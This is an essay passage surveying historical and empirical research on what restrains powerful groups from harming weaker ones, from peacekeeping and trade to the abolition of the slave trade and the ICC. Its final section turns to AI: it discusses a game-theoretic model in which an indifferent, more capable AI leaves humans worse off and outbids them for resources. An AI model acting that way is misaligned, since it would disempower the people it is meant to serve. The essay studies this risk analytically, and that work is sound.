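Fearon and Laitin, who found that ethnic violence was rare in Africa, also modelled how groups prevent it. They assume that people know the members of their own group well but have trouble telling outsiders apart. If someone from group A cheats someone from group B, B's members can't easily find the culprit. They can punish everyone in A, which may set off a spiral of retaliation, or they can ignore the offence and trust A to punish its own member, provided that B does the same. Fearon and Laitin call the second arrangement in-group policing.

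A hypothetical example shows why it can work. Suppose a trader deals with outsiders one day in ten, earns 1 from a day of honest trade, and gains an extra 3 if he cheats an outsider.

1. If the outsiders refuse to trade with anyone from his group for 20 days, he loses about 2 and still comes out ahead. Every honest trader in his group also loses 2.
2. If his own group refuses to trade with him for 20 days, he loses about 18, and nobody else suffers.

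A longer boycott by outsiders might deter someone who cheats them, but then a single misunderstanding could stop all trade between the groups. In-group policing, in which each group punishes its own members for wronging outsiders, survives mistakes better because each quarrel stays small.

The evidence for this mechanism consists mainly of case studies, such as that of the Daasanach elders who stopped the raid, so nobody has a good estimate of how much violence it prevents. The mechanism works only if each group has enough authority over its members and believes that the other group will do its part.

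In-group policing doesn't require a stronger third party, but it works best when the groups are roughly equal. A group has a good reason to punish its own offenders if their victims could otherwise take revenge or stop trading. California's settlers had little to fear from the Indians they attacked, and an 1850 state law barred courts from convicting a white man on an Indian's testimony. But India arrests people who land on North Sentinel, even though the islanders could never retaliate. A much stronger group can therefore police itself, but it needs another motive, such as a moral belief.

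### States and peacekeepers

Many small societies escaped cycles of revenge only when a state took control. Glowacki writes that first contact with states was often destructive and sometimes increased violence for a time, but that fighting between tribes then usually fell sharply. The homicide rate among the Gebusi of New Guinea, which had been very high, dropped to zero. Some older Tiwi in Australia considered it a blessing that the government had ended their raids. States punished raiders, but they also offered young men new ways to win status, and goods such as steel axes that people were afraid of losing if they fought.

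In this case peace depends on a stronger third party. That party can itself become the danger, as in Rwanda, where the state organised the killing. Some of Glowacki's critics, including the anthropologist Anne Pisor, therefore distinguish peace that groups make themselves from pacification by an outside power.

UN peacekeepers are a weaker kind of third party, since they usually arrive with the consent of both sides and seldom try to defeat either. In *Q&A*, an interview by Legatis (2011), the political scientist Page Fortna explains that they work partly by making a return to war less attractive and by calming each side's fears about the other's intentions. They can also investigate ceasefire violations before a small incident starts a new war. This reduces the commitment problem, because a side that disarms no longer has to rely only on its enemy's promise.

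Fortna (2004) studied whether peace after civil wars lasts longer when peacekeepers are present. The UN does not send them at random, so she first examined where they go and then adjusted for factors that affect both their arrival and the chance of renewed war. Peacekeeping still made peace more stable. In an interview, Fortna says it halves the risk of another war. Selection is less worrying here than for most institutions because peacekeepers often go to difficult places, so a simple comparison may understate their effect.

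Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013) studied attacks on civilians during African civil wars from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month in a conflict with no UN troops and fewer than 2 in one with 8,000. Deaths were also lower where there were more UN police, but not where there were more unarmed observers. In 2014 they estimated that 10,000 UN troops reduce battle deaths by more than 70%.

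The civilian figures are averages from a statistical model, so sending 8,000 soldiers would not necessarily almost end the killing of civilians in a given war. Matthew Kocher published a critical reanalysis of Hultman and colleagues' results in 2014, and they defended their findings the next year. But many other studies support the same conclusion. According to the journalist Sam Ratner, scholars of peacekeeping agree that it reduces violence against civilians, often substantially. In a 2020 research review, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, Walter, Howard and Fortna concluded that the useful questions now are how, when and why peacekeeping works.

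Stopping the fighting may be easier than settling the dispute. *Peacekeeping*, an article in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, calls the idea that peacekeepers help the parties reach a lasting agreement "wishful thinking." If a ceasefire makes a stalemate bearable, leaders have less reason to make painful concessions. Peacekeepers have been in Cyprus since 1964 and the island is still divided, but a stalemate is much better than a war for the people who would have died in the fighting.

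Peacekeepers can do little if the countries behind them withdraw their support. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when the genocide began. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops, and two weeks into the genocide the Security Council voted to reduce the force to 270. In August 2025 the Security Council voted to end the mission in Lebanon after 2026. Two months later UN officials announced that they would have to send home about a quarter of the UN's more than 50,000 peacekeepers because of a shortage of money, mostly caused by unpaid American contributions.

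If Hultman and colleagues are right, cuts on this scale will lead to more deaths. Håvard Hegre, Hultman and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2019) simulated different peacekeeping policies for 2001 to 2013. They estimated that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have saved 150,000 lives compared with having no peacekeepers, at about $1.3 million per life.

Peacekeepers can protect a weak group from a stronger one, as long as an even stronger power supports them. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto any mission the Council proposes. When Britain and France joined Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, they vetoed Security Council action, so the General Assembly created a peacekeeping force. But Britain and France withdrew mainly because the United States put financial pressure on Britain. The peacekeepers could not have driven them out, and no other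 country could put similar pressure on the United States.

### A share in government

Groups may also have less reason to fight if each has a share of power. In a 2010 study of ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2005, Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min recorded whether each group had real influence in the central government. Groups without it were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power. Larger groups and those that had rebelled before were also more likely to rebel. But fewer than one in fifty excluded groups began a rebellion in an average year, so exclusion alone is not enough to cause a war.

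Power-sharing gives a group something to lose by fighting and a way to learn what the government is planning. It also makes the government's promises more credible, because ministers and army officers from the group can resist if the government breaks them. But they can also use their positions to seize power. Philip Roessler argues that some African rulers expelled rival groups from government because they feared a coup, even though this made a civil war more likely.

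Rulers may include the groups they already trust, which makes it hard to tell whether inclusion itself prevents conflict. Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Cederman addressed this in 2016 by using differences between colonial empires. French rule tended to favour groups near the coast, while distance from the coast mattered less under British rule. Some groups therefore had a better chance of power at independence for reasons that had little to do with how peaceful they were. They still found that exclusion increased the risk of conflict. Their method assumes that the colonial differences affected later wars only through access to power, which nobody can fully verify.

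Rwanda shows how dangerous the change to shared power can be. In August 1993 Habyarimana's government signed an agreement that gave the rebels seats in the cabinet, along with 40% of the soldiers and half of the officers in a new joint army. Hutu extremists who stood to lose their positions opposed the agreement. It made some powerful people among them more desperate, and some of the extremists went on to organise the genocide.

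Power-sharing usually depends on some balance of strength, though it does not always need a third party. A government has a strong reason to include a group that could otherwise start a war, but much less reason to give ministries to a few hundred people in a forest. An outside power can force a government to include a weaker group, but the arrangement may fail when that power leaves.

### Democracy

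Democracies very rarely go to war with each other. Leaders who need votes may avoid wars that voters would have to fight and pay for. Democracies may also find it easier to make believable threats and promises, because they conduct much of their politics in public. Critics have long suspected that something else, such as wealth or shared alliances, explains the peace.

Kosuke Imai and James Lo tested this suspicion in 2021 by asking how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole relationship between democracy and peace. They found that it would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs of countries. By their measure, the relationship is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

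This makes several rival explanations look weak. Douglas Gibler argues that settled borders lead to both democracy and peace. But many pairs that include a dictatorship also have settled borders, or no common border at all, so settled borders are very unlikely to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies, as they would have to be to explain the peace. However, Imai and Lo's method can't identify which feature of democracy keeps the peace, and their result covers only wars between states.

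Democracy offers much less protection to people who have no vote. California's elected governor and legislators funded the killing of Indians. The voters gained land and bore little of the danger, so the need to please them did not restrain the government. Democracies have also fought many wars against undemocratic states. A minority inside a democracy may lose every election, which is one reason researchers study power-sharing separately.

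Democracies can stay at peace even when one is much stronger than the other. The United States could easily defeat Canada, but the two have not fought since the War of 1812, which is encouraging for anyone who has to live beside something stronger. But the two countries also trade heavily and have fought together in several wars, so democracy may not be the only reason for the peace. This restraint also may not last everywhere. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then about to return to the presidency, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, another democracy.

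### Trade

Trade gives both sides something to lose if they fight. Glowacki quotes an anthropologist who said that groups in the Solomon Islands were tempted to fight but kept long truces because each badly wanted what the other had to offer. But trade is not enough to prevent war, since Germany and Britain were among each other's best customers in 1914.

Studies of whole countries disagree about whether trade promotes peace or only follows from it. In 2004 Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny allowed for effects in both directions and found that conflict reduced trade, but not that trade reduced conflict. In 2010 Hegre, John Oneal and Bruce Russett reanalysed the question and found that trade did promote peace once they properly accounted for the size of countries and the distance between them. In 2008 Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that two countries that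 trade more with each other are less likely to fight, but that trade with the rest of the world can make a war between them more likely, because each then depends less on the other.

Saumitra Jha's 2013 study of Indian towns deals with selection better than most studies do. In the Middle Ages, Muslim merchants had an advantage in trade across the Indian Ocean, partly because of their links to the Middle East and the pilgrimage to Mecca. Hindus in the ports could not easily copy that advantage or take it by force, so both communities gained by working together. Jha found that the medieval trading ports were five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950 than otherwise similar towns, although Europeans had ended the Muslim merchants' dominance two centuries earlier. From 1950 to 1995, the ports were still half as prone to riots as similar towns.

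The old ports were mostly towns with natural harbours, and a harbour is unlikely to make people tolerant except through trade. In Jha's explanation, trade protects people only if each side offers something that the other cannot produce for itself or seize. Such trade can therefore protect a militarily weak group without any third party, as long as its partner still needs it.

### Meeting the other side

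Ordinary contact may also reduce hostility between groups. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact works best when people meet as equals, cooperate towards a common goal and have the support of the authorities. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green found only 27 randomised experiments on contact that measured its effects at least a day later. Contact usually reduced prejudice, by 0.39 standard deviations on average, but few of the experiments took place near a war.

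Salma Mousa (2020) organised football leagues in northern Iraq for Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. She randomly assigned teams to receive either extra Christian players or Muslim players. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize and to sign up for a mixed team the next season. Six months later, they were also more likely to be training with Muslims.

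The players' behaviour hardly changed away from football. They were not clearly more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event. Their opinions of Muslims in general did not consistently improve either. They had learned to trust the Muslims they played with, or others like them in the league, but mostly did not extend that trust to strangers.

Newer trials suggest the kind of contact matters. Matt Lowe (2021) put Indian men from different castes into cricket leagues. Those who had teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, while those who faced other castes as opponents generally made fewer. In a later experiment at an Indian food factory, Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned workers to all-Hindu or mixed Hindu-Muslim teams. In jobs that required close cooperation, mixed teams at first produced about 5% less, but the difference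 disappeared within four months and the Hindu workers' attitudes to Muslims improved. In jobs that required little cooperation, mixing did not improve attitudes.

The researchers in these trials assigned people at random, so the results cannot be explained by friendlier people choosing to mix. But the trials measured friendship, trust and cooperation, and none could test whether contact prevents killing. Many people in the Rwandan genocide killed neighbours they knew well, which is a reason not to assume that it does.

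Contact of this kind also relies on equality and a third party. Mousa's players had the same status on the field, and the league's organisers set the rules. Contact without these conditions can be violent, as when raiders come to a village to take slaves.

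## Have moral norms and laws restrained the strong?

When one group is much stronger than its neighbours and no outside power keeps order, the neighbours' safety depends partly on norms and laws. Norms are shared expectations about how people ought to behave, and laws put such expectations in writing. Fry and colleagues found that norms against war were the feature that best distinguished peace systems from other societies, but the peace may have come before the norms. A sceptic would add that the strong obey norms only when it suits them.

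Good behaviour alone can't settle this. A country that doesn't want its neighbour's land acts just like a country that wants the land and thinks it would be wrong to take it. Some kinds of evidence can tell them apart:

- The strong obey the norm even when doing so costs them a lot.
- Their behaviour changes when the norm changes, although their interests stay the same.
- They extend the norm to people who cannot retaliate and have no powerful friends.

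The last kind matters most for people living beside a superintelligence, which might have nothing to fear from them.

### The norm against conquest

In the nineteenth century a state that won territory in a war could usually keep it legally. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which 63 nations joined, outlawed war except in self-defence and so ended the right of conquest. Many people consider it the most foolish treaty ever signed, because the Second World War began 11 years later. The Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro think it worked. They and 18 students examined every known case since 1816 in which a state gained territory during a military conflict, and they give the results in Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*:

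| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests | one every 10 months | one every 4 years |
| Land taken per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
| Average state's yearly risk of conquest | 1.33% | 0.17% |

An average state could expect to lose territory to a conqueror about once in 75 years at the earlier rate and about once in 590 years at the later rate.

The pact may not have caused this large decline. War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law* points out that, by Hathaway and Shapiro's own count, there were 1.21 conquests a year before the pact and 1.15 a year in the two decades after it. *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, a review of their evidence, reports that the amount of land taken had already been falling for some time before 1928.

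Hathaway and Shapiro answer that the victors of the Second World War reversed almost all the conquests made after 1928, including those from before the war, such as Manchuria, which was returned to China. But as History News Network objects, it took the most terrible war in history to force the conquerors to give the land back, and the Soviet Union kept much of what it had taken. Conquest became rare only after 1948, when nuclear weapons, American alliances and growing trade were also making it less attractive. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that these things mattered. We therefore can't tell from the timing how much of the change was due to the norm.

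Counting only successful conquests also leaves out many attempts. Altman (2020) found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that attempts to take over whole countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of countries remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area quickly and hoped that the owner would not fight for it. They tend to choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman makes the same case at greater length in his book *Taking Territory* (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026).

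States seem to hold back more out of caution than moral conviction. They still take land when they think they can do so without serious consequences, though taking an empty island does much less harm than taking a country.

Many small countries could not defend themselves against a large neighbour for a week, yet nearly all of them have survived. The norm against conquest may depend partly on fear, because an attacker that does not fear its victim may still fear a third party. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Without outside powers willing to punish conquest, the norm would probably protect weak countries much less.

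The powers that championed the norm against conquest now look less reliable. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal credits norms with much of the decline in conquest after 1945, but points out that the United States began to champion the norm only after it had finished its own conquests. The norm also protects borders better than governments or people. The American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq overthrew both countries' governments but left their borders unchanged.

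Three years later, RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) described the norm as "now crumbling". More states may attempt conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other countries recognise the transfer. Fazal (2025) introduced an article as "an obituary of sorts" for the norm, and added, "I'd be happy to be wrong." The American president has meanwhile threatened to take over Canada, Greenland, Gaza and the Panama Canal. A norm gives little protection against the strongest country if it relies on that country to punish offenders.

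### Rules that protected only insiders

The norm may change rather than disappear, because a different version existed before 1928. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) shows that European states took no established colonies from one another between 1815 and 1914. Competition for colonies caused none of the 18 wars between European powers in that period, compared with 4 of 29 in the previous hundred years.

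In 1885 Russia and Britain nearly fought over Panjdeh, on the Afghan frontier, and in 1898 a French expedition confronted a much larger British force at Fashoda in Sudan. The European powers settled both disputes by negotiation. They were bargaining over other people's land, and in the same period they conquered most of Africa and much of Asia.

Goettlich thinks European powers respected one another's colonies more because of law and shared ideas than because of fear. They saw one another as "civilized" and therefore entitled to legal protection. Even the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that no treatment of "a barbarous people" could violate the law of nations. Weak countries such as Portugal and the Netherlands kept large colonies throughout the nineteenth century, so stronger states also respected colonies whose owners could not have defended them. But a state that attacked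 a weak European country might still have had to fight a strong one, and the norm covered exactly the countries where that risk existed.

The same ideas also helped Europeans justify conquest. Goettlich describes how General Hubert Lyautey won over a sceptical French public by claiming to be civilizing Morocco. People can be harder to restrain when they believe they are improving others than when they know they are stealing. Such exclusion also outlasted the colonial conquests. After the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson supported self-determination for the Poles but did not respond to appeals from Egyptians and Indians.

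### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The strongest case of a powerful state accepting losses to protect outsiders is Britain's effort to end the Atlantic slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape chose it for *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) because they knew of nothing comparable in modern history. Their test is demanding. A state must justify its policy on moral grounds, the policy must leave the state's citizens worse off on balance, and most citizens must know this. The policy's supporters must also bear some of the losses themselves, rather than impose them all on others.

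Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807. At the time, British ships carried 52% of the Africans transported across the Atlantic as slaves, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Both shares were rising. In 1833 Parliament voted to free more than 800,000 slaves in the colonies and to pay their owners £20 million, about 5% of a year's national income, but to pay the freed people nothing.

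Britain also tried to stop other countries' slave trades. It pressed them to sign treaties that would let the Royal Navy search their ships, and kept patrols off West Africa for half a century. In 1850 it fought a short undeclared war with Brazil, burning slave ships in Brazilian harbours. Brazil then began to enforce its own ban. Cuba, the last large market, followed in 1867.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, in its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, and that the campaign cost it 1.78% of its national income every year for 60 years. By comparison, rich countries' development aid averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid that recipients had to spend on the donor's goods.

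The items in their table add up to 1.95%, so the estimated total seems to leave one of them out. More importantly, the navy, diplomacy and special courts cost only 0.05% a year, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09%. Most of the rest is business that Britain could have had if it had continued the trade, and nobody knows exactly how much that would have been. If only direct spending counts, the campaign cost a smaller share of income than modern aid does. But giving up a profitable crime is still a real sacrifice, and a strong group has to make that kind of sacrifice to leave a weak one alone.

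In 1944 the historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism. The New York Review of Books points out that if Williams was wrong, the abolition campaign is evidence that moral convictions can sometimes prevail over material interests.

The figures are evidence against his argument. Slavery was still expanding in 1807. By 1850, Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen from 55% to 15%, while plantations in other countries that still imported slaves grew quickly. Kaufmann and Pape also reject the idea that Britain wanted the naval bases it acquired in West Africa, which were thousands of miles from its important trade routes. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, likewise concludes that people deliberately ended the trade because they thought it was wrong.

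A political explanation is harder to dismiss. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, argues that reformers in the British elite saw abolition as a fitting goal for an empire that had lost its American colonies. By 1807 British politicians also knew that the United States was likely to ban slave imports the next year, and they did not want the Americans to get the moral credit. This may explain the timing of the first ban, but it explains less well why Britain kept paying for abolition for decades, despite the disputes this caused with France and the United States.

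Votes in Parliament provide more direct evidence about motives. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied attempts to end the naval patrols. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they found that support for continuing the patrols came mainly from principled opposition to the slave trade. They also found that the patrols had only modest success. The pressure on Brazil mattered more than the patrols. The navy freed about 150,000 people, while more than 2 million crossed the Atlantic as slaves between 1811 and 1850 alone.

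Fear of retaliation can't account for Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Slaves in British colonies could rebel, as they did in Jamaica in 1831, and abolitionists used that danger as an argument for emancipation. But Africans on a Portuguese ship bound for Brazil were no threat to Britain.

The core of the abolitionist movement consisted of Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Many of them feared that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. They also saw slave owners as part of the same corrupt establishment that denied them equal rights at home. Kaufmann and Pape therefore think the movement owed less to concern for all humanity than to a wish to save England's soul. An AI with ordinary sympathy might still lack both motives.

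The abolitionists were also lucky in their political circumstances. Most Britons already thought slavery was wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, but no strong movement against it formed until the 1780s. After the electoral reform of 1832, abolitionist Protestants made up about 21% of voters. The gap between the two main parties was never more than 16 percentage points in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so offending these voters could lose either party an election. Kaufmann and Pape call such an alliance between politicians and a committed moral minority a "saintly logroll".

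Even then the commitment had limits. In 1846 Parliament gave in to demand for cheaper sugar and removed the extra duties on foreign sugar, including slave-grown sugar. Sugar production and demand for slaves rose sharply in Cuba and Brazil. Later in the century European governments used the fight against slavery to justify taking African land. King Leopold II presented his rule of the Congo partly as a campaign against slave traders.

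### The Genocide Convention and the courts

The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges states to prevent genocide as well as to punish it. An international court first convicted someone of genocide in 1998, when a UN tribunal found a Rwandan mayor, Jean-Paul Akayesu, guilty. The norm against genocide did not lead American officials to act during the killing in Rwanda in 1994, but it did affect what they said. They avoided the word "genocide", partly because they worried that using it would commit them to act.

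The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states about the Genocide Convention. In 2007 it ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent the 1995 genocide of more than 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar in 2019 over the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and South Africa brought one against Israel in 2023 over Gaza. Israel denies committing genocide. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts while the case continued, but it has no police or soldiers to enforce its orders.

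The International Court of Justice drops some cases without deciding whether the accusation is true. In 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide by arming the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which the Emirates denies. The court removed the case from its list that May because the Emirates had joined the Genocide Convention without accepting the court's authority over such disputes. The RSF took the Sudanese city of El Fasher less than six months later.

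Governments can also misuse the Convention's moral authority. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Vladimir Putin claimed to be stopping a genocide of Russian speakers. Ukraine challenged this claim at the International Court of Justice. The court ordered Russia to suspend the invasion, but Russia refused.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity committed since July 2002. In October 2025 it convicted Ali Kushayb, a leader of the Janjaweed militias, of crimes committed in Darfur about 20 years earlier. The Rapid Support Forces, which grew out of those militias, carried out the massacre in El Fasher the same month. The prospect of a trial did not deter those who carried it out, though they had good reason to consider it.

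One conspicuous failure doesn't show that the court never deters anyone, though. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, studied 101 countries with recent civil wars over the years 1989 to 2011. They distinguish legal deterrence, in which people fear prison, from social deterrence, in which they fear losing legitimacy, foreign aid or support at home. They then estimated how three things changed the number of civilians that governments deliberately killed:

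| Change | Deaths for every 100 otherwise expected |
|---|---|
| The country joins the ICC | 53 |
| The ICC opens one more investigation a year, over three years | 57 |
| The country strengthens its own laws against such crimes by one step | 61 |

Countries where the number of human rights groups grew also had fewer killings, but mainly if they had joined the International Criminal Court. Jo and Simmons take this as a sign of social deterrence, since such groups can hold a government to its promises.

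The main problem with these figures is that governments choose whether to join the court, and a government that doesn't plan to kill civilians has less reason to stay out. Jo and Simmons tried to correct for this by controlling for democracy, civil war and other differences, and by matching similar countries, but a government's intentions are hard to measure. OpenGlobalRights' *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* adds that the court's failures in Libya and Sudan aren't evidence against the finding about membership, because neither country had joined.

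Interviews in Kenya, where more than 1,000 people died in violence after the 2007 election, also raise doubts about whether joining the International Criminal Court (ICC) deters violence. OpenGlobalRights' *Lessons from Kenya* reports that when Kenya joined, its political leaders did not realise that they themselves might have to go to The Hague. The researchers also found no sign of social deterrence. Membership seems to deter rebels even less, although OpenGlobalRights' *Running numbers on ICC deterrence* suggests that they kill fewer civilians once investigations begin.

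The evidence makes some deterrence plausible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Deterrence also depends more on fear than the campaign against the slave trade did. Legal deterrence works only on people who might be arrested. Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in 2025, after he had lost power and fallen out with his successor. But when Putin visited Mongolia in 2024, its government ignored its duty as an ICC member to arrest him. Social deterrence could in principle work on someone nobody can arrest, as long as that person still wants other people's approval or help.

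### The laws of war inside armies

Soldiers often have complete power over prisoners and unarmed villagers. The laws of war forbid killing them, and soldiers usually obey. They do so partly out of fear, since each side may treat prisoners well so that the enemy will treat its captured soldiers well too. But soldiers may also have come to believe in the rules.

*The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 study by Terry and McQuinn for the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes three reasons people follow a norm. Some calculate rewards and punishments, some want to fit in with their group, and some have made the norm part of who they are. We should expect only the last kind of person to obey when nobody is watching.

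Andrew Bell surveyed and interviewed 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 members of the Philippine army. In one experiment, soldiers had to advise their commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians were likely to die. Some read that a legal officer thought the attack would break the law, others read that most of their unit thought it unethical, and others read both. Among Australian officers, reading both reduced support for the attack the most. Lower ranks responded less to either statement.

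In another experiment, Bell varied how many of a soldier's comrades opposed an attack. More opposition made soldiers more reluctant, but the effect levelled off once about half the unit was opposed. This is encouraging because trainers don't have to persuade everyone, but it also means that a soldier's restraint can depend heavily on their comrades.

Soldiers in both armies said that the threat of punishment mattered, but that informal norms and "army values" mattered more. In 2004 the ICRC recommended teaching the laws of war as law and avoiding moral arguments, because people's values shift during a conflict. Terry and McQuinn instead recommend teaching the law together with the values behind it.

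Survey answers may not predict what soldiers do in battle. When Australian instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week and then pushed them to act illegally in an exercise, many complied. The cadets were shocked when they heard recordings of the exercise. Evidence from real wars is scarcer, but Terry and McQuinn cite another study by Bell, of American units in Iraq and Afghanistan. Bell found that units whose officers had more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians, even after he allowed for differences in the officers' ability to lead in combat.

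Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?*, reports similar results from US Army surveys (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). The full report, ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, also reports that soldiers' desire to protect their comrades and gain a military advantage makes them less willing to hold back.

Armed groups can also show restraint because it serves their interests. In April 2017 fighters looted the whole town of Kodok in South Sudan except for the hospital. The ICRC had asked commanders on all sides to spare it, but its staff later concluded that a major reason was the commanders' wish to keep the population from leaving. In Afghanistan, Western forces had a practical reason not to harm civilians, because each time they did, support for the Taliban grew.

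Loyalty within a unit can lead soldiers to protect civilians or to hide murder, depending on whether the unit values restraint. In 2020 an official inquiry led by Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 Afghans, most of them prisoners. None of the killings happened in the heat of battle, and comrades had helped to cover them up. These men belonged to one of the two armies that Bell surveyed. They were well trained and had little to fear from the people they killed.

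Some restraint survives when soldiers have no reason to fear the other side, but most of the evidence comes from armies that can still punish their own members. This evidence shows that people can internalize a norm, but not how long they would follow it if they no longer faced any punishment.

### Leaders who stepped back from genocide

Leaders, rather than soldiers, usually decide whether a massacre becomes a genocide. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Scott Straus examines why leaders chose genocide in some African crises but not in others. He compares Rwanda and the Darfur region of Sudan, where genocide occurred, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where it did not. All five governments faced a serious threat from armed rebels whom they associated with a particular ethnic or regional group. Studying only the genocides would have shown what they had in common, but not whether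 the crises without genocide shared those features.

Straus concludes that the main difference was the "founding narrative", a story that leaders had told for decades about who the country belonged to. Rwanda's leaders after independence said the state belonged to the Hutu majority, whom the Tutsi had once oppressed. Sudan's rulers identified their state with Arabs and Islam. When war came, leaders in both countries could present a whole group as a permanent enemy they could not compromise with.

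In Côte d'Ivoire, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president from 1960 to 1993, had instead preached dialogue and welcomed migrants from neighbouring countries. The first presidents of Mali and Senegal also described their nations as made up of many peoples. Mali's army killed Tuareg and Arab civilians during a rebellion in the 1990s, but the government kept seeking a settlement and did not try to destroy the rebels' ethnic groups.

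Straus also finds restraints that came from self-interest and outside force. Mass killing would have ruined the cocoa trade that Côte d'Ivoire depended on, and French troops and UN peacekeepers were there from early in its civil war. Five countries are too few to measure how much each factor contributed. A founding narrative may also be partly a result of peace, since leaders find it easier to preach tolerance when groups already get along.

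Still, the stories came long before the crises, so leaders did not invent them to explain decisions they had already made. The stories also affected how leaders saw a weaker group, not only what they feared from it. If Straus is right, this restraint could survive without fear of retaliation, as long as the strong continue to regard the weak as part of the same community.

That can change within a few years. After Houphouët-Boigny died, his successor promoted the idea of *ivoirité*, or "Ivorianness", which cast doubt on whether many northerners and the children of migrants were really citizens. A civil war followed in 2002, and about 3,000 people died in the violence after the 2010 election. The violence did not become a genocide, and Straus thinks the older story is part of the reason.

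## Does the human record carry over to AI?

The Ivorian groups that Houphouët-Boigny described as one nation were all human, which an AI would not be. Step 4 of the argument from history is that an AI with human-like motivations would relate to humanity, at best, as one human group relates to another. Critics can object that people have ties to one another that they would not have to an AI, so the danger may be greater than it has been between human groups. They can also object that people can shape an AI in ways that nobody could shape a neighbouring tribe, which may make the danger smaller.

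### Ties that an AI would lack

Hostile human groups often have relatives in common. Hutu and Tutsi intermarried, and although this did not prevent the genocide, it gave some Hutu a reason to hide people. AIs will not have this reason to protect humans, because they will never have human relatives.

Human groups have also often been close enough in strength to hurt one another, partly because they grow slowly. Raising a soldier takes nearly two decades. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AIs able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than people, as well as more powerful. The copies would need computers to run on, but factories can build computers much faster than people can raise children.

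Finally, strong groups have often kept weak ones alive because they needed their labour. Mohseni (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to work out what happens when that need ends, in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, humanity and an AI divide a stock of resources. In the simplest case, the AI cares nothing about people and gives them resources only in exchange for their work.

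1. Suppose the AI's inventions make resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI.
2. Suppose 30% of the AI's output depends on human work. The AI can gain from giving people anything up to 30% of the resources, so both sides can be better off together.
3. Suppose better robots reduce that 30% to 5%. The AI will now give people 5% at most, which leaves them worse off than before AI existed.

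Only the AI's dependence on people matters in this calculation, not its capability. Even in the second step people may do badly, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if the talks failed, and that may be less than they had before. They also lose their bargaining power if the AI can get the same work from someone else, because groups offering identical work will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal.

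People could also win concessions by threatening to damage the AI. Mohseni expects this to work less well over time, because the same damage is a smaller loss to an AI that produces more. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them, and this didn't require any hostility toward the animals.

Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but the model does not prove this. AI might still need people if new kinds of human work keep appearing. An AI that needs nothing from people might also want nothing they own, and so could leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this, but points out that an AI with open-ended goals could always use more land, energy and materials, and could outbid people for them without a war.

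### Advantages that no conquered people had

Humans are, or at least expect to become, weaker than AI, but for now they can shape what it is like. Developers decide what an AI learns from, examine its internal workings, and discard versions that behave badly. The Moriori had no such control over the people who invaded their islands in 1835.

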